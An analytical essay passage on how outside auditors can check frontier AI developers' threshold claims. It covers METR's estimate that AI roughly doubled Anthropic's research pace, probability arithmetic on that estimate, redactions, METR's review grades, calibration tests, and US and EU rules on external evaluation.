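A reader can turn METR's interval into a rough probability. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, the spread is

σ = ln(2.8/1.5) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.16,

and the chance that the true figure is above 2, for a middle estimate of *m*, is

P = 1 − Φ(ln(2/*m*) / σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With *m* = 1.9, this is about 37%.

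However, a lognormal curve can't match all three of METR's figures, because one that runs from 1.5 to 2.8 has a median of √(1.5 × 2.8) ≈ 2.05, rather than METR's 1.9. That curve gives a 56% chance of a value above 2. A lopsided curve, with a median of 1.9 and a wider upper half, fits all three figures and gives a chance of about 40%.

The next table keeps the same spread and changes only the middle estimate.

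| Middle estimate | Where it comes from | Chance of being above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | METR's figure with other developers' models included | 1% |
| 1.63 | dprkay's slope after a jump at Mythos | 10% |
| 1.7 | The part of the acceleration that METR credits to AI | 15% |
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate | 37% |
| 1.97 | The indicator in Anthropic's private report | 46% |
| 2.05 | The middle of METR's interval | 56% |

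These are illustrations, and neither METR nor Anthropic has published such a probability. The choice of analysis matters far more than the width of the interval. The chance would be almost zero at the low end of METR's wider range, 1.1, and 99% at the high end, 2.9. Someone who thought every value in that range equally likely on a logarithmic scale would put the chance of a value above 2 at about 38%.

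A more basic objection to this calculation is that it ignores what people had good reason to believe before they saw the data. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their most aggressive model-based forecast, made less than three months earlier, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Suppose an assessor had started with a middle estimate of 1.2 and a 4% chance of anything above 1.7. If the data then point to an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 with the spread above, the assessor should settle on about 1.5, with less than a 1% chance that the figure is above 2.

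Lifland and colleagues instead moved their forecasts a long way towards METR's figure. That seems reasonable, because METR had seen a good deal of evidence besides the index, but it means their forecasts depend on METR's judgement as well as on the published numbers.

With the earlier cost-loss cut-off of 2%, most of these disagreements would not affect what Anthropic should do, because a developer should apply the same safeguards at 15% as at 56%. If "below" required a probability under 5%, the developer also could not report it at any of these probabilities. Only someone who trusts the figure of 1.4, or who started out very sceptical, would reach a different conclusion.

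### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

The 1.7 in the table comes from METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Progress at 1.9 times the old pace is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would raise the pace to 1.72 times the old one. Lifland and colleagues also arrive at 1.7. Applying the same 80% to the middle of the interval would give 1.84, with a 30% chance that the figure is above 2.

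METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but it was much less sure about the 80% figure. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it was due to AI.

One researcher described how AI could have doubled the pace of research. People used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and with AI they could try far more of them. But an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, so the company speeds up by much less than the individual researcher does.

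Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how large the difference is. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in this assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. In the earlier example, where each normally triples in a year, two years of progress in one means 81×. Computing power supplies 3×, so algorithms have to supply 27×, which is three normal years of progress on algorithms. Cotra allows for two to three times.
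2. Better algorithms need both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of researchers' speed, so researchers have to work four to nine times as fast.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's guess for today is about ten times, though substantially more or less is plausible.

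In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the estimate. The match is weak support, though, because staff voted with emoji, METR itself regarded the polls as very loose evidence, and programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The argument is more useful as a warning against comparing staff's own speedups directly with the threshold. Staff who say they work twice as fast are reporting far less than the threshold requires, because under the argument's second step alone, doubling their speed would speed up work on algorithms by only about 40%.

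### Whether 1.9 is the right number to compare with 2

Cotra concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The disagreement is mostly about which comparison Anthropic should make, although the table of probabilities makes Cotra's conclusion look overconfident.

| Figure | Compared with | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's threshold | The pace expected without significant AI help, and the fastest sustained pace before it | Whatever Anthropic "observes or expects" |
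| "Not yet by a factor of 2" | The pace without AI | Up to July 15, 2026 |
| METR's 1.9 | Anthropic's earlier pace | October 2025 to October 2026 |
| 1.7 | The same, counting only the part due to AI | Autumn 2026 |

Cotra reads the threshold as requiring the overall pace to double, with AI as a plausible cause. On that reading, the relevant figure is METR's judgement of "about twice", and the 80% share is more than enough to make AI a plausible cause. If AI alone has to double the pace, the relevant figure is 1.7, which would probably place Anthropic below the threshold.

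The baseline also matters, because METR compared recent progress with a trend, whereas the threshold refers to the fastest sustained pace. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. If, for illustration, Anthropic's fastest sustained pace had been 20% above METR's baseline, 1.9 would become about 1.6. On the other hand, if the difficulty of research would have slowed progress without AI, as in the example behind the July rewording, AI's contribution is larger than 1.7.

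The dates matter because the pace may have changed quickly. In one run of their model, Lifland and colleagues assumed an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. Linear interpolation gives about 1.4 in mid-July, the date the August report covers. In that case, "not yet by a factor of 2" was clearly true in July, and METR's autumn estimate doesn't contradict it.

But the same line reaches 2 around the end of February 2027. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A company that "expects" to reach double the pace meets that part of the threshold before it gets there, and the word "expects" alone doesn't limit how far ahead to look. An assessor could reasonably give a 15% probability that AI has already doubled the pace and an 80% probability that it will do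 so within a year. Anthropic should therefore report the two probabilities separately and give a date for the second.

### The determinations that followed

Anthropic's published estimates rose through the autumn. According to Mowshowitz, the company estimated a speed-up of "at least" 1.5 times in the Opus 5.5 system card in September, and about 1.7 times in the system card for a smaller Haiku model. METR's estimate was 1.9 times when it included the newer internal models.

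An estimate of "at least 1.5" is only a lower bound, so the true figure could be 1.6 or 2.5. To show that it is below the threshold of 2, Anthropic needs an upper bound below 2, but the upper bound of METR's interval is 2.8.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Cotra notes. METR published its assessment on November 5. Anthropic's system card put Mythos 5.2 below the threshold on November 9, and a new filing put the company above it on November 10. When the probability of having met the threshold is near 50%, a small change in the evidence can be enough to change the wording this quickly. But an investor who read the two filings might think that something important had happened in the few days between them.

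Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's result, and thought that people who changed their views a lot in response had misjudged earlier evidence, including the figure in the Opus 5.5 system card. He criticized the biology determination for Mythos 5.2 because Anthropic had never said what score would count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic has specified a score for AI research, but this still leaves room for dispute, because an analyst can get anything from 1.1 to 2.9 out of the same index. The developer also needs to fix the method in advance, including which models and benchmarks to use, how to set the scale, and which earlier period to compare with. Hong and colleagues fixed their method in advance in the novice trial.

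Even if Anthropic commits to one method, it might later find a flaw in it. It could then report results from both the old and revised methods for a while, as it could after rewording a threshold.

### The redacted evidence

Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions, but METR says the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa quotes METR as acknowledging that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

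Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, responded in a post on X, which Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI was speeding up the company's research, but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, but said the missing details had commercial value and might help rival developers speed up.

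Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions, but thinks they were worth accepting if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the assessment. He suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. He also thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the index does. He may be right, but METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. The full evidence therefore might not settle whether the figure is above or below 2.

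McCandlish's defence is reasonable for training metrics and forecasts of future models. If AI is speeding up research this much, describing how could help competitors and accelerate the race. But the defence does not explain why Anthropic told METR in August that a speed-up above 2 was plausible, yet told the public only that it had not happened yet. Competitors could not learn how Anthropic achieved such a speed-up from a published probability that it had.

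## How auditors can check a claim about a threshold

Because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence about its pace of research, the public has to rely on outsiders who have seen it. An outside auditor can check four things, and a developer may do well on one and badly on another.

| What the auditor checks | What the auditor needs | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the developer followed its framework | Dated records of tests, decisions and approvals | The framework may ask for too little |
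| Whether it reported its evidence accurately | Raw results and the private version of the report | The evidence may be weak |
| Whether its reasoning supports its stated confidence | The whole argument, with its assumptions | The evidence may have misled everyone |
| Whether its conclusion is true | Evidence from outside the developer's report | The conclusion may not stay true for long |

Anthropic published its February report on automated research, as its policy required, but miscounted one answer in its 16-person staff survey. METR agreed with the report's conclusion but thought the reasoning did not establish it.

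When Anthropic rewrote its policy that month, it routinely required only the first check. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that an outside party reviews once a year whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments. The policy required outside review of a Risk Report only if a model was "highly capable" and Anthropic considered the report significantly redacted. A model counted as "highly capable" if it could replace a large, leading research team, or make one much faster, in a field where rapid progress might endanger international security or upset the balance of power. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic would in effect be "grading its own homework". The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not, Mowshowitz notes. METR reviewed parts of that report by agreement with the company.

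### METR's three grades

In its review of the February report, METR picked five claims that supported Anthropic's argument and assessed each on three dimensions. Adequacy of information is whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly or left ambiguities that it could easily have resolved by sharing more. Analytical rigour is whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the report is calibrated about the strength of its evidence. Agreement is METR's own view of the claim, based on evidence from any source.

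| Claim (shortened) | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
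| The risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident about the first claim, its Risk Reports will need to be more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

These grades come from an updated review, which assumed that Anthropic would correct the survey result. METR recommends the original version, in which the miscounted answer was a significant issue under adequacy of information.

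Separate grades are more useful than a single verdict because they show what needs fixing. METR graded the claim "agree" but found "significant issues" with the reasoning, so Anthropic can see that it should improve its argument. If METR had instead found the reasoning sound but disagreed with the claim, that would suggest METR had evidence Anthropic lacked.

METR's rigour grade partly depends on whether it agrees with the report's conclusion. METR defines a "significant" issue as one that creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but doesn't affect the report's key conclusion, and a "critical" issue as one that makes METR significantly disagree with that conclusion. METR says it would probably have called some of the issues critical if evidence from outside the report had not reassured it. The same flawed survey could therefore have received a worse grade if the model had been stronger.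 METR could avoid this by first grading the argument as if the report were the only evidence, and then giving its overall view.

METR also did not give its own probability, so its agreement that the risk is "very low" is as vague as Anthropic's rating. METR did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons, saying it lacked the relevant expertise.

### Access, redactions and vetoes

METR's terms improved during 2026, but not steadily. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that METR ran early in the year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six members, and Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's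 Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) adds that the company cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

| METR's work | What METR could see | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February–March | Each company's most capable internal models, with their raw chains of thought | Redact or anonymise information, or withdraw silently, but not approve the public report |
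| Review of Anthropic's February report, March–April | A private supplement, including the survey questions | Redact the review or veto it altogether |
| Test of Mythos 5.1, published in September | The model for ten business days, benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and one interview | Review and edit METR's summary |
| Study of Anthropic's pace of research, August–October | Unreleased models' scores, the private Risk Report and about 15 employees | Refuse individual requests and redact anything non-public |
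| Team inside Anthropic, from October | Internal tools and systems, with almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk team | Require some redactions, but not veto publication |

Anthropic did not use its veto in the spring and made no redactions to the review. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would at least have noticed if the review had never appeared.

The four-company pilot offered less protection because any company could leave before it approved the use of its non-public information, and readers would not have known. Suppose one review in five would find a serious problem, and companies withdrew from half of those. Of every 100 reviews, METR would publish 80 that found no serious problem and 10 that found one, so readers would see a problem in one published review in nine.

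Even without a veto, a company can control what readers learn by redacting evidence. In the November study of Anthropic's pace, METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended significantly on the missing information. Such a statement lets readers know where they are relying on METR's judgement, but doesn't help them check it. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

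An evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the November study, but it can't do this work unless companies give it access. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced the four-company pilot. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. In November it disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. These disclosures make METR more credible, but they don't remove the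 pressure to stay on good terms with companies, which a regulator with a legal right of access would not need to do to keep its access.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outsiders should focus on auditing yet, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate the important questions themselves and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators' work, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. For capability thresholds, this is a good argument for making claims clear before paying someone to check them, since an auditor can't verify that a model doesn't "significantly" help novices if nobody has defined the word.

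### Why a clean record proves little

Auditors can check a forecaster by comparing its past probabilities with what happened, but they need many models for strong evidence. As the earlier example showed, ten models with no known crossing of a threshold are only weak evidence that the estimates were good.

Say that a developer puts the probability of a crossing at 1% for each new model, and a critic puts it at 5%. If the critic is right and the cases are independent, the chance of *n* models without a crossing is 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at *n* = 59:

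0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%.

At one determination a month, 59 cases would take almost five years. Even if the developer's 1% estimate is right, there is only a 55% chance (0.99⁵⁹) that none of the 59 models crosses. An honest and well-calibrated developer would therefore fail this test almost half the time.

Real determinations are also less informative than the same number of independent cases. A developer that judges ten models with the same tests could make the same mistake ten times, and some crossings may never be discovered.

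Scoring the probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better:

| | No crossing | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer says 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| Critic says 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| Who does better | Developer, by 0.0024 | Critic, by 0.0776 |

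Until the first crossing, the developer scores better in every case, regardless of who is right. One crossing cancels the advantage the developer gains from about 32 cases without one. Until a crossing occurred, a regulator that rewarded good scores would in practice reward whoever stated the lowest probabilities.

### Predicting the next results

Auditors can get a useful record much faster if developers predict results that will soon be known. Before testing a new model, a developer could write down 90% ranges for 20 quantities, such as the experts' median rating of how much it helps or the number of working days it saves a team. A calibrated developer should miss about two of the 20. An overconfident developer whose "90%" ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time should miss about eight. If the auditor treats five or more misses as a failure, the calibrated developer has about a 4%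 chance of failing and the overconfident one about a 95% chance. Twenty predictions are therefore enough to detect serious overconfidence, whereas 59 determinations are barely enough to distinguish 1% from 5%.

This calculation also assumes that the predictions are independent. If all 20 concern one model and it is much better than expected, most of them could miss. The developer would do better to predict a few results for each of several models, and to include tests by outside groups. It should avoid saturated tests, because it is easy to predict that the next model will score between 95% and 100% on them.

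The developer has to register its predictions before it sees the results. If the predictions are confidential, it can publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the file that contains them. The developer later gives the auditor the file, and the auditor recomputes the hash, which won't match if even one digit has changed. The auditor should require the developer to reveal every file it registers, so that it can't register several sets of predictions and reveal only the best.

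A developer can predict test scores well and still be wrong about the threshold, just as an expert can predict a virology score without knowing what would happen in a laboratory. The developer can partly address this by also registering what it will conclude from each result. For example, it could write that if a team's plan scores at least 6 out of 10 for feasibility, it will raise its probability that the model has crossed CB-2 from 10% to at least 30%. An auditor could then check whether the developer did so, even if nobody ever learns whether the 30% was right.

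### Raw data, private versions and dissent

An auditor who has the raw data can check whether the developer reported its tests properly, without rerunning them. Suppose a model failed thousands of attempts at a task. If the auditor reads 100 randomly chosen failures and finds none caused by a broken tool or a grading mistake, the 95% upper bound on the share of failures with those causes is about 3%. It matters that the auditor chooses the sample, because a developer could pick 100 failures without these problems. The auditor can also analyze the raw data with other reasonable methods. The choice of method can change the result a lot, as it did for Anthropic's speed-up, where estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. But the auditor can't tell from the data how the model would have done in a test that nobody ran, so an auditor who suspects poor capability elicitation needs access to the model itself.

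Auditors can also compare the private and public versions of a report, which takes less work. METR did this in its October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report. It found that Anthropic had marked its redactions accurately and that the reasons Anthropic published justified the redactions on balance. In March 2026, METR made the same comparison for the report on Opus 4.6, from which Anthropic had redacted five passages (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

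Auditors would be most informative if they reported how the private version would change a reader's estimate. Someone who reads that a speed-up has "not yet" reached a factor of 2 might think there is a 10% chance that it has, while someone who has read the private August report might think the chance is 40%. An auditor could publish both figures without revealing trade secrets. Companies might respond by writing less down in private, so auditors should interview staff as well as read documents.

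Recorded dissent can show how much doubt a final rating leaves out. Anthropic already shares unredacted Risk Reports with its "regular-clearance" staff and gives employees an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of its policy, according to Williams and Freund. Before management announces its decision, an auditor could ask a random sample of these staff for the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, and publish the answers without names. If management says 3% and a quarter of the sample says 20% or more, the developer should have to explain the difference. The US nuclear regulator has a formal process for dissent, in which an employee can file a "differing professional opinion" for others to review.

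Dissenters can be wrong, and an employee who objects to every release will eventually be right about one. Asking them for a probability and a reason makes it easier to tell good dissent from habitual objection. Auditors should record their own disagreements the same way. Brinsa notes that METR's team did not all agree that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR could have published each member's estimate.

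Auditors need more than access to do any of these checks well. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, as saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

### The 2025 grading of safety frameworks

Some outsiders grade the frameworks instead of the claims made under them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They published each score with the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

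| Area | Median score | Best score on each criterion, combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The right-hand column describes a hypothetical company that follows the best practice among its peers on every criterion. This company would still score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which covers how a developer sets an acceptable level of risk and turns it into measurable thresholds. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but that practices for analysing frontier AI risk may still need to be developed.

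All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues want a tolerance to state both the probability and the severity of harm. Without one, an auditor can check whether a model is above or below a threshold, but not whether the threshold is in the right place. Seven of the companies also scored zero for involving internal auditors.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do more or less than they write down, that the scores reflect whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. A company could therefore score well by stating a precise risk tolerance that nobody knows how to measure, while a careful company with a short framework could score badly.

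The standard itself is also open to objection. Siméon Campos, lead author on the risk management proposal behind the criteria, is also one of the graders. A low score against nuclear practice will not persuade someone who thinks nuclear power is a poor model for AI, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in so young a field. The combined score may also be somewhat too high, because taking the best of twelve subjective scores on each criterion favours scores that were too generous. If so, the score for risk analysis should be even lower than 39%.

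Publishing the reasoning partly addresses the complaint about subjectivity, since anyone can look up a score and dispute it. The grades are most useful for finding missing commitments and seeing whether companies later weaken existing ones. They are of very little use for judging whether a particular threshold determination is true. They are also dated, because Anthropic replaced its framework two months later.

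### What the laws require

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses whether a model has reached them. When the developer releases a new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. SB 53 doesn't require developers to have an outside audit or to state a probability or confidence level.

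The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that honestly and reasonably places a model below a threshold therefore does not break the law by being wrong. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the redacted and full versions.

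Fines can reach $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Fining developers for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write vague rules. An auditor can easily show that a company broke a promise to test every three months if it waited five, but would find it harder to show that a company broke a promise to test "as appropriate".

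New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state amended it to follow California's SB 53 closely, so it also relies mainly on published frameworks that developers must follow. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor or attach a probability to a determination.

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and a company can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice. The Code's safety and security chapter calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers, allow a safety margin for uncertainty, and estimate when their models will reach tiers they have not yet reached. Those estimates can be ranges or probability distributions, and signatories have to explain the assumptions behind them. When they release a model, they must tell the EU's AI Office why they consider the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable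 conditions that justification would no longer hold.

The Code also requires independent external evaluators to test a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Signatories send the AI Office samples of the inputs and outputs from their tests, so officials can reanalyze some of the results. But the Code allows qualitative estimates of risk, so a signatory can call a risk "low" without giving a number. Much of what signatories send to the AI Office is also not public.

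### The White House deadline for auditors

A voluntary agreement is about to make outside audits of frontier developers more common in the United States. The White House said on December 3, 2026, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline follows from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September. Anthropic says companies promised in the accord to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators".

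A company can hire an auditor by December 31 without completing an audit by then. The companies' minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so they will choose their auditors before those standards are due. The phrase "auditors or evaluators" could also cover very different work. An accounting firm could confirm that the required people signed the required forms, while a group like METR or SecureBio could test the model and dispute the company's conclusion.

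Anthropic says it is working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. In February it argued that broader outside review was not feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. Williams and Freund replied that a commitment to work with such organisations would help create them. The six companies' contracts should now provide some demand for these organisations, but an auditor's report will be hard to interpret unless the contract specifies which claims the auditor will check and what information it can see.
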